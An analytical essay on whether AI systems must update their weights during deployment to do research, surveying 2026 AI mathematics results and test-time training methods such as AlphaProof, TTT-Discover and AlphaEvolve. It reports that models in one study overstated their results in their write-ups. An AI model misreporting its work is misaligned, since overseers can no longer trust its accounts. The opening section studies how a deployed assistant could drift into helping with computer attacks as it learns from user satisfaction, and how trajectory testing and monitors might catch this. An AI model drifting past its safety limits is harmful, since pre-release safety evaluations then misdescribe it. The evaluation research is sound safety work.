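A model's refusals are stored in the same weights as its other abilities, so an update that damages one skill can also weaken its safety training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical programming assistant that learns from users' satisfaction. Some users object when it refuses to help with an attack on a computer system, and many of them are security professionals with good reasons. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns to help with these attacks. The safety report written before its release no longer describes its behavior accurately, even though nobody has attacked the assistant.

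Ordinary training has already produced unexpected side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational style made a model mention goblins more often. This side effect was harmless, but testing only the rewarded style would not have revealed it.

Cursor can test every new version before release because it has one shared model and automatic tests. Testing every version would be much harder if each customer had separate weights, or if the safety tests required experts to spend a long time trying to get dangerous help from the model.

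Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing not only the released version of a system but also the path it might take as it learns, which they call its trajectory. Before release, evaluators would put many copies through long series of simulated sessions, some with ordinary users and some with people trying to corrupt the system. They would pause the learning at intervals to measure what each copy could do and how it tended to behave.

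Suppose evaluators run 100 copies of the programming assistant through 50 simulated weeks each (the numbers here are invented). Each copy starts out refusing 99% of malware requests, but seven end below 90%, and all seven spent many sessions with users who argued about refusals. The evaluators could train a monitor on these histories to forecast such a decline. If a customer's copy began to follow the same path, the monitor could raise an alarm while the refusal rate was still high.

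The proposal covers context and notes as well as weights, because an agent with fixed weights and a year of notes may also differ from the one evaluators tested.

Forecasting might fail for two reasons. Tiny differences in experience could grow until two nearly identical copies behaved quite differently, as small disturbances do in the weather. A system might also have stable patterns of bad behaviour that didn't appear in any of the simulated histories. Nobody yet knows how common either problem is. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend starting with today's systems and building new ones so that operators can pause or reverse the learning when forecasts become unreliable.

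The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version before evaluators have to test it again. A KL penalty could help enforce this limit, but only for the kinds of text on which the developer measures it. The initiative also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the model learned. Logs would help explain a failure but not repair it. An operator can delete a bad note, but there is no reliable way to remove a single lesson from the weights. The operator may therefore have to restore an earlier version and lose everything the model has learned since.

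## Research by pre-trained models: proofs, experiments and hypotheses

The systems that Cursor and Microsoft updated after release got better at completing code and playing small grid games. Models with no announced weight updates during their work achieved much more in 2026, mostly in mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), no single AI result was yet a "world-beating breakthrough" in April, though some matched work in professional journals. In May, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

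In September, another OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about the equations of fluid flow. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that theoretical computer science progressed more that day than in the previous three decades. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

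### The Unique Games proof

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002 as a doctoral student. A unique game has variables, a set of labels, and constraints between pairs of variables. For each label given to one variable in a pair, the constraint permits exactly one label for the other.

Suppose three variables, x, y and z, each take the label 0, 1 or 2, where adding 1 to 2 gives 0, and the constraints are y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and x = z + 1. Starting from x = 0 gives y = 1 and z = 2, and the last constraint leads back to x = 0, so all three hold. If the last constraint is x = z instead, every starting label leads to a contradiction, so at most two of the three can hold.

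If an assignment satisfies every constraint, a program can find one easily by picking a label for one variable, following the constraints to label the others, and trying another label if they clash. This method fails when the best assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints but not every one. Khot conjectured that, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies 99% of the constraints from games in which no assignment satisfies more than 1%, and that the same holds for percentages even closer to 100 and 0. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as thousands of well-known problems for which nobody has a fast method.

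The conjecture matters because it implies many other results. One concerns Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The best known fast method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist and Aaronson's wife. She had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by "some crazy recursive construction".

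A code here is a way of writing a label as a list so that a test can catch most fakes by reading only a couple of entries. The traditional choice is the long code, which encodes label i out of k by going through every string of k bits and recording the i-th bit of each. With two labels, the strings are 00, 01, 10 and 11, so label 1 becomes 0, 0, 1, 1 and label 2 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. With 20 labels, each label's encoding has more than a million entries.

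A noise test picks a random string, makes a copy in which each bit has, say, a 10% chance of flipping, and checks whether the list has the same entry for both. A correct long code passes 90% of the time, because each entry depends on only one bit of the string. A fake list that records whether most of the bits are 1 passes only about 80% of the time when there are many bits. One that records whether the number of 1s is odd passes about 55% of the time with ten bits. Gaps like these let a proof turn a good approximate solution of the game into a solution of some other problem already known to be hard.

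The model's code differs from both the long code and its more compact relative, the short code. Moshkovitz called it "alien craziness", though she still thinks there may be a proof with a more natural code. She also noticed that the model had proved the conjecture's main consequences, including the one about Max-Cut, directly, without using the conjecture.

Human experts had also been looking for new codes. Dor Minzer of MIT had worked on related questions for seven years. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that he began to hear rumours on September 11 that OpenAI had a proof. Three days later he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page paper. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), they used a new error-correcting code to prove the 4-to-1 conjecture, a weaker relative of Khot's. So leading researchers probably knew that a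 new code was needed, and the model contributed one that worked for the full conjecture.

People supplied the conjecture and twenty-four years of theory around it. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI says most results in the release came from one prompt to one agent. But *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so for most of the others outsiders can't see whether the prompt contained a hint.

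Lean verified the proof, but it was poorly explained. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help, with irrelevant citations and "lots of name dropping of previous work". She had to ask GPT-6 Astra what the noise test guaranteed, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. Evidently, a model can find a new construction without being able to present it well. This matters to Byrnes's argument because a fixed-weight model has to pass its ideas on to its later contexts in writing.

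### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

A 3-SAT problem asks whether yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition names three variables, such as "a or b or not c". With n variables there are 2^n settings to try. People had found faster methods, but they all took time 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that no algorithm can do better than this. Researchers then used it to argue that many other problems were hard too.

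Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. The algorithm uses no randomness, and it even counts the sets of answers that work. OpenAI's model reached a similar result independently. Its bound, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) sets out, has an exponent of about

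n × (log log n) / √(log n),

times a constant. The hypothesis required the exponent to stay above cn, so the proof has to show that the factor multiplying n shrinks to zero. It does, though extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant ignored:

| Number of variables | Factor multiplying n |
|---|---|
| 2^16 (65,536) | 4 / 4 = 1 |
| 2^64 | 6 / 8 = 0.75 |
| 2^256 | 8 / 16 = 0.5 |
| 2^1,024 | 10 / 32 = 0.31 |
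| 2^65,536 | 16 / 256 = 0.06 |

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every set of answers unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms, so the discovery is about what is possible in principle.

Anthropic describes what people contributed in two sentences, saying that an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on October 16 "with 14M output tokens and no human input" and that researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The hypothesis itself came from people, as did the 92 works in the reference list. These include several on octonions, a number system with eight components, and on the rank of tensors, which are grids of numbers in more than two dimensions. Björklund and Kaski had already connected tensor rank with hard search problems in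 2024, by showing that a well-known conjecture about tensor rank and one about hard search problems could not both be true. Judging from the references, the model greatly extended a connection that a few specialists knew about.

Claude's result also has a Lean proof. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that AI models wrote the Lean version, reviewed it, and compared it with the printed paper. Who wrote the Lean code matters little, because the proof checker tests every step mechanically. The comparison with the printed paper depends on the models' judgement. But two laboratories reached the same conclusion separately, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof within days.

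### What the companies have disclosed about the weights

Neither company has disclosed whether its model's weights changed during the work. Language models normally run with fixed weights, but a company could run an internal research model differently from its products.

The dates leave it unclear whether the weights of OpenAI's model were fixed while it did this research. OpenAI began training the model on August 28, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that agents solved that problem on September 5, about 88 hours after the first of them started. The model was therefore in use within five days of the start of its training. Either the training was very short, or OpenAI was using early versions of a model that was still changing. The model had solved more than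 100 problems by September 21 and 372 by October 6, so the later proofs may have come from different weights than the earlier ones.

That would be training across problems, which doesn't necessarily involve learning from the problem being solved. The low cost makes learning from each problem less likely for most of the results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. If the estimate covers everything OpenAI spent on a problem, it is probably too small to include a separate training run for each one. A few results took more computing, including a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they might have been, and OpenAI hasn't described what it did differently.

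Some of the results also build on one another. The model's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem (whether an algorithm can tell if any given equation has a solution in fractions) depends on two other new results from the same release. Four other papers cite the result about the zeta function. At least over a few weeks, this is the accumulation that Byrnes thinks needs new weights. OpenAI probably put the earlier papers in the model's context, but it could also have trained the model on them.

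If the Claude research model's context window was about the size of Fable 5.1's, its 14 million tokens of output would have filled the window at least 14 times. In that case, the model must have carried its progress forward in notes or summaries, or divided the work among several agents. Weight updates could have helped, but they aren't needed to explain anything in Anthropic's account.

Training on recent ideas can also make a model's discovery look more independent than it was. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent almost a year on problems related to Navier–Stokes, putting their drafts into OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions, and said that he got no answer. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company could not rule out that de-identified data from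 their use of its products had helped improve its models. There is no evidence that their work reached this model. But if frequent retraining on users' recent work becomes normal, it will be hard to tell what a model worked out itself from what it learned from users.

### Variation, testing and persistence

Anthropic has described one piece of research in enough detail to check it against Sutton's view that discovery requires variation, evaluation and retention. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at a famous hypothesis about the zeta function. Anthropic reports the work took two Claude Code sessions and 31 million output tokens.

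1. Claude first came up with 650 ideas and tried them. None worked.
2. Sumner told it to try again. It spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are further copies of the model with their own contexts. They wrote hundreds of Python scripts and ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the function.
3. The subagents refereed one another's work. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they found a new lower bound.
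4. Claude had subagents search for counterexamples, download 54 papers to make sure that nobody had found the bound before, and prove it again from scratch.
5. It offered to write the result up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then examined it.

The system generated variations, tested them and recorded what worked, keeping all of this in scripts, files and contexts. This fits Sutton's account of discovery but counts against the stronger idea that discovery needs a learner whose weights keep changing.

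The account is also a small example of judging which results matter. Instead of the result Sumner had asked for, Claude returned one that it had recognised as new and worth reporting. But Sumner had chosen the subject, and a bound on a famous function is easy to recognise as interesting. Still, none of the 372 solved problems provides even this much evidence about choosing questions, because people posed them all.

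Sumner mostly offered encouragement, such as "keep going", which Anthropic thinks helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. Someone who stopped after the first 650 ideas could easily have concluded that a frozen model can't do this kind of research. As far as Anthropic's account goes, the changes between the failure and the success were how long the model persisted and how it organised the work.

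This makes the model's failures in the October release harder to interpret. It solved roughly 9% of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. Some of the rest may need ideas that the model can't form, and others may only need more than three hours. The October result about the zeta function ruled out zeros with a real part above 7/8. Six weeks later, Anthropic's models proved the full Riemann hypothesis, that every nontrivial zero has a real part of 1/2.

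For Navier–Stokes, at least, OpenAI's agents found their solution without relying on Lean to check their steps. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. The agents must have been able to tell good steps from bad ones in their own reasoning well enough to reach a correct proof. The model was not always right, however. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the papers in its big release and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

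### Are these new concepts?

The code in the Unique Games proof is the best evidence so far against Byrnes's claim that language models have produced no useful new conceptual frameworks. The model couldn't look the code up, so it had to define it, work out its properties, and use them in a long argument. This means it was building on an idea of its own. If its weights stayed fixed, it did all this in context.

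Byrnes could answer that a code is an object rather than a framework. The model had been trained on everything published about codes and approximation, and it extended a mature theory by one step. His test is much harder, since a model with no exposure to linear algebra would have to learn the whole field. Several of the other results look like combinations of known ideas. The counterexample to Erdős's conjecture used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Broad pre-training should make this kind of discovery easier.

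I doubt anyone can draw a sharp line between a combination and a new concept, but it is easier to observe whether other researchers adopt the idea. The early evidence of adoption is positive. It includes the two simplified proofs and Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that the new 3-SAT method gives a faster way to simulate a whole class of theoretical computers. Nobody has yet reported using the Unique Games code for anything else, and Moshkovitz's hope for a more natural proof suggests that people may eventually replace it.

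The amount of text also matters to Byrnes's technical argument. The 10,000 tokens he imagined could carry only about 21 kilobytes from the top of the network back to the bottom. Claude's 14 million tokens could carry up to about 30 megabytes, around 11 times the size of the deep Q network in his example. Claude couldn't read all of those tokens at once, and most of them were probably calculation and dead ends. But a project of this size may be long enough to develop several ideas that build on one another.

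In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow says that in 2022 he thought it a distant dream for AI to fill in the details of one of his proofs, and that he has now given up predicting what it will prove next. He makes an exception for the P versus NP problem, which is, in effect, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He believes it "requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own".

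Nineteen days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP differ (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Whether they differ is an algebraic version of the same question, and theorists have treated it as a warm-up for the original since the late 1970s. It compares two similar-looking formulas. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants of large grids are easy to compute, but the new proofs show that permanents are not, because the number of additions and multiplications they need grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

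In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 3, 2026), Fortnow still advises readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. If an AI system with fixed weights did settle it by a new technique, Byrnes's position would be very hard to defend. Continued failure would be much weaker evidence for his position, because people, whose brains change all the time, have also failed to settle the problem for over fifty years.

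### Experiments that fell short

The record in machine-learning research is much weaker. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method and compared the results with a recent human method that neither had seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

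Epoch AI also tested two newer models that had learned about the human method in training. They did better but still did not fully solve the task. Having the key idea in the weights was not enough, so part of the difficulty must be putting a method into practice, such as choosing the right experiments or noticing why one failed. Byrnes's argument doesn't explain this part of the difficulty.

It is unclear how much weight updates would have helped, since Epoch AI had no version of the models that learned as it worked. Reinforcement learning (RL) could in principle use the measured gain as its reward. But each attempt involves training another model, so even thousands of dollars would pay for only a few, and RL has almost nothing to reinforce if the agent scores close to zero every time. If the reward came from the agent's own assessment of its results, training would favour the kind of exaggeration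 found in the write-ups.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to give a failure rate, but they do show a difference between writing software that runs, which is easy to test, and answering a research question convincingly, which takes judgement. A useful next step would be to give the agents the original authors' objections and let them try again, once with the objections in context and once after training on them. If only training helped, that would be evidence for updating the weights.

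The contrast with mathematics suggests that getting feedback is a large part of the problem. A model can check a line of a proof by reasoning and abandon a bad idea within minutes, but it has to run experiments to find out whether a new training method works. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, the weights were fixed in both kinds of work, so fixed weights alone can't explain why the mathematics went so much better. The models in the two studies were also older than those that produced the October proofs, which may account for some of the difference.

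Expert opinion is one substitute for an experiment that is too slow or expensive. Bao and colleagues (2026) had thousands of scientists rate AI-written hypotheses. A panel of that size evens out individual taste, but a rating given before the experiment measures only how promising an idea looks. Silver and Sutton illustrated the same problem with the example of judging a cake by its recipe. The ratings may also undervalue ideas that are strange but correct. Moshkovitz's first impression of the Unique Games paper was that it "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics", and without the Lean proof many experts might have stopped reading.

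### Einstein's leap

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026) that language models lack something more basic, a way to leap from experience to a general principle. Philosophers call this leap abduction. Language models are good at finding patterns in data and are getting good at deduction, but in Einstein's picture of science, which Zahavy starts from, the leap comes first. The scientist then deduces consequences from the principle and compares them with further experience.

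Zahavy's example is general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity agreed with nearly every measurement of the time, so a search for patterns in the data would have given little reason to replace it. In 1907 Einstein imagined a person in free fall and realised that they would not feel their own weight. He concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region, and he began a new theory from this idea. Zahavy argues that a system that has only read text lacks the kind of physical imagination Einstein used.

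The proofs of late 2026 do not refute him directly, because they answer questions that people had already asked, using axioms that people had already accepted. The best reply is that finding a proof also involves leaps. Khot's conjecture does not specify what code to use, and the logic of yes-or-no variables does not suggest tensors. In each case the model had to guess that some object would help before it could deduce anything from it. A guess about how a proof might go is not so different in kind from a guess about how gravity might work.

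Zahavy could respond that the model finds out fairly soon whether a guess about a proof is useful. Einstein took eight years to turn his principle into a theory, and the first famous test came during an eclipse in 1919. The models have not shown that they can hold on to an unproven principle for that long. But this argument is about what language models can imagine and how they judge their guesses. If they can't make the leap, updating their weights after each experiment will help only if the updates teach them to make it.

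The eight years matter more for this question, because Einstein spent much of that time learning the geometry of curved spaces, which he didn't know when he began, with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann. A modern model already has that geometry in its weights, so it could skip the step that required the most learning from Einstein. But its training data also includes general relativity itself. A fair test would need a model as capable as today's but trained on nothing written after 1907, and the existing models with such early cutoffs are far too small.

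## Training on a problem while solving it

Einstein had to learn new geometry partway through his problem. A few AI systems do something similar through test-time training, which updates the model on the problem it is still trying to solve. Researchers can run the same model on the same problem without the updates, and this comparison gives the most direct evidence on whether learning during the work helps discovery.

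### AlphaProof's practice problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, using a network with 3 billion weights. Given an unfinished proof, the network suggests possible next steps and estimates how many more the proof needs, and a tree search uses both to decide what to explore. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe what the system does when a long search isn't enough:

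1. The language model Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as simpler versions, generalisations and possible lemmas. If the problem is about all whole numbers, a variant might cover only the even ones.
2. Promising variants serve as starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants per problem.
3. A copy of AlphaProof's network tries to prove or disprove the variants and the original, and Lean checks the results.
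4. The network trains on the successful proofs and disproofs. Failed attempts don't change the weights.
5. The updated network tries again, and the process ends for that problem once it proves the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems it attempted, after two to three days of this training on each. One of the three was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems.

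The table gives its success rates on past Olympiad problems (excluding geometry) and on the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. A TPU is Google's AI chip.

| Method and average computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

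Training added about 15 points on the Olympiad problems and 17 on the Putnam, but it used 1,000 times as much computing as the longest search. Search had also improved with more computing, gaining 10.5 points on the Olympiad problems when it went from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, a 360-fold increase. If search had kept improving at that rate, another 1,000-fold increase would have added about 12 points, most of the 15 that training added.

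More search might have stopped helping well before that, however. Hubert and colleagues found that the final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with a short search, while earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search. Better weights can therefore achieve results that more search can't, but that improvement came from the main training, which took about 80,000 TPU-days.

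### When most attempts score zero

An example with invented numbers shows why AlphaProof needs the variants. Suppose a proof requires two ideas. The model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the first and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the second. One attempt in a million therefore succeeds. The model makes 512 attempts, trains on the results, and repeats.

Training on the problem alone can't help when the verifier gives credit only for a complete proof. Almost every batch will score all zeros, and as with GRPO, the model learns nothing from such a batch, so later attempts are no better than the first. A success would give the model something to learn from, but by then the problem is solved.

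Now suppose the verifier can also check the first idea separately, as a lemma. Each batch has a 40% chance of at least one success. With the update rule from the two-button example, one success raises the model's chance of finding the first idea from 0.1% to about 0.27%. Two successes in the next batch would raise it to about 2%. The batch after that should contain about ten successes, and the model will soon find the idea most of the time.

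A fixed-weight model can benefit from the lemma too, because the harness can save its proof and include it in the context of every later attempt. The table shows the chance of solving the whole problem in another 2,560 attempts, or five batches.

| What the system has done | Chance per attempt | Chance in 2,560 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned and saved nothing | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% |
| Trained until it finds the first idea half the time | 1 in 2,000 | 72% |
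| Saved the first idea, with fixed weights | 1 in 1,000 | 92% |
| Saved the first idea and trained, making the second five times as likely | 1 in 200 | More than 99.9% |

Saving the lemma works better than training the model to rediscover it. Training helps most when practice on the lemma teaches the model a skill that also helps it find the second idea. The model might gain some of that skill from a note, but only if it can use what it reads.

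Practice problems can also come from an existing collection. Hübotter and colleagues (2025) propose a method called a test-time curriculum, in which the model chooses tasks related to its target from a large collection and trains on them with RL. Their paper, *Learning on the Job*, is different from the 2026 bank study of the same name. Each task needs only a verifier, whereas earlier work on such curricula trained models on worked solutions. The model can learn from its successes on these tasks even if it always fails at the target. But this only works if the collection contains tasks close enough to the target, which is less likely for a new research problem than for a standard programming task.

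### Training for one excellent solution

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) introduce TTT-Discover, a method they use only on problems with a continuous score, such as a program's running time, rather than an all-or-nothing one. A slightly better attempt therefore earns a slightly higher reward. They define a discovery as any solution that scores higher than the best one known.

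Ordinary RL tries to raise the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent solution, however bad the other attempts are. The method therefore gives extra weight to the best attempts. In the form that *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) gives, the training maximises

J = (1/β) × ln(average of e^(βR)),

where R is an attempt's reward and the average is over attempts from the same starting point. When β is close to zero, J is the average reward, and as β grows, J approaches the highest reward.

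Suppose a safe approach always scores 0.6, while a risky one scores 1 in one attempt out of ten and 0 in the rest. Their average rewards are 0.6 and 0.1, so ordinary RL favours the safe approach. With β = 10, J is still 0.6 for the safe approach, but for the risky one it is

(1/10) × ln(0.1 × e^10 + 0.9 × e^0) = 0.77.

Training now favours the risky approach, which is the right choice if a score of 1 would be a discovery.

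A large β can make training unstable early on, and a small β gives too weak a signal later, when improvements are tiny. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each starting point, raising it until the weighting of the attempts has a KL divergence of ln 2 from equal weighting. This is about as selective as ignoring half the attempts and weighting the rest equally.

The method also reuses earlier attempts. It keeps up to about 1,000 of the best solutions and gives each solution s a priority:

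priority(s) = Q(s) + c × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the best reward that the model has reached by modifying s, or the reward of s if the model hasn't modified it yet. P(s) is larger for higher-ranked solutions. T counts all the times the model has built on a saved solution, and n(s) counts the times it has built on s or its descendants. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. A high-ranked solution that the model has rarely built on gets a bonus, which stops the search from concentrating on one solution.

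In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 64 attempts from each of eight starting points, and the method then updates a LoRA adapter once. A full run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500 with the open model gpt-oss-120b.

### The same model without the updates

Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied the method to mathematics, programming and biology. One problem, which Erdős posed in 1955, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, so that the most common difference a − b occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} are an optimal split, because the differences −1, −2, 2 and 1 occur once each. For very large n, researchers look for a density function that describes A, and each function they find gives an upper bound on the smallest possible count for the most common difference.

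The autocorrelation problems also ask for functions that give good bounds. In the kernel contest, programmers tried to make an operation from AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein model, run faster on graphics chips. One of the two programming contests involved catching fish with a net, and the other involved planning production. The biology task was to remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells.

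| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Same model, 25,600 independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation problem (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation problem (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Kernel on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
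| Fishing contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Production contest, millions (higher) | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 |
| Removing noise (higher) | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover beat independent attempts by the same model on every problem in the table, and it beat every earlier result except on the second autocorrelation problem. But in another kernel contest its programs were no faster than the best human entry, and it only matched the best known ways of packing circles into a square. On the Erdős problem, independent attempts also beat the earlier record, achieving more than a third of TTT-Discover's improvement over it.

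The independent attempts differed from TTT-Discover in having fixed weights and in starting from scratch each time. A further test on the kernel contest separates the effects of these two differences. Every setting used the same number of attempts, and the numbers are the running times of the best program in microseconds.

| | Starting from scratch | Building on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
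| Training for the average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Training for the best reward | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Reusing earlier solutions brought most of the improvement, without any change to the model's weights. Training then reduced the running time by another 42%, which beat the best human program's 1,371 microseconds. Training did almost nothing when each attempt started from scratch, and training for the average reward did little even when the model could reuse earlier solutions.

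This is good evidence that weight updates can lead to a discovery that the same number of attempts with fixed weights would miss. But it comes from one problem, and the table gives one best program for each setting. The comparison also matched the number of attempts, not total compute, and the extra compute for training could have been used for a longer search.

The winning programs seem to improve on existing methods rather than introduce new concepts. The organisers of the kernel contest said the program used a strategy similar to that of the best human entries but carried it out better. The biologist Eric Sun called the noise-removal method a simple improvement on an existing one and warned that a better benchmark score might not lead to new biological insight.

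### AlphaEvolve's search with fixed weights

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, keeps its discoveries in a store of programs outside the language model. The model reads some of the best programs so far and writes modified versions, an automatic evaluator runs and scores them, and the good ones go into the store. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the store ranks programs by measures such as score and diversity and deletes some when it is full. The model's weights never change, but the programs in its prompts improve, so later attempts have better starting points.

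The programs are often search procedures themselves. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes giving each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best mathematical object found so far. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. Suppose one program lowers a bound from 1.60 to 1.52 and can't improve it further. The system keeps the object that gives 1.52, and another program, perhaps one better at small adjustments, continues from there.

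Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine reports that it beat the best known result for 23, matched it for 36, and fell short on the other eight. The improvements were small. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert might have obtained any one of them in a few months, but his team, who weren't experts in many of the fields, needed only a day or two for each.

The choice of model mattered more on harder problems. On the first autocorrelation problem, Georgiev and colleagues could beat the published bound with a cheap model for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions.

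Advice from a human expert almost always led to much better results, and on one problem it was enough to tell AlphaEvolve that a construction of a certain size existed. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the system was good at finding new combinations of standard ideas but was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. The proofs of autumn 2026 show that AI systems can now go well beyond this, though it isn't known whether those systems' weights stayed fixed.

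AlphaEvolve contributed to one discovery that nobody had asked for. Jordan Ellenberg and other mathematicians used it to look for ways of shuffling a deck of cards that maximise a certain measure of complexity. It wrote a program of about 50 lines, and Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. This led the group to enormous hypercubes, or higher-dimensional cubes, hidden in a structure that mathematicians had studied for decades. They were able to recognise why the result mattered because it was in readable code, and it would have been much harder to notice if it had been stored in a model's weights.

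### Better memory as a rival to training

TTT-Discover's fixed-weight search could reuse solutions but kept no general lessons from its attempts. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether adding such lessons could replace training. The researchers removed the weight updates from TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve, a similar method, and added two kinds of notes.

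One set of notes contains practical advice, such as how to avoid an error that made earlier programs fail. The other contains strategies, which the model extracts by comparing each improved program with the one it came from. Before the model modifies a program, it chooses strategies that might help and writes instructions for applying them to it. The model follows the instructions in half of its attempts and ignores them in the rest, to keep exploring.

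| gpt-oss-120b, building on earlier solutions | Fixed weights, no notes | Weight updates | Fixed weights with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First autocorrelation problem (lower) | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| Second autocorrelation problem (higher) | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |

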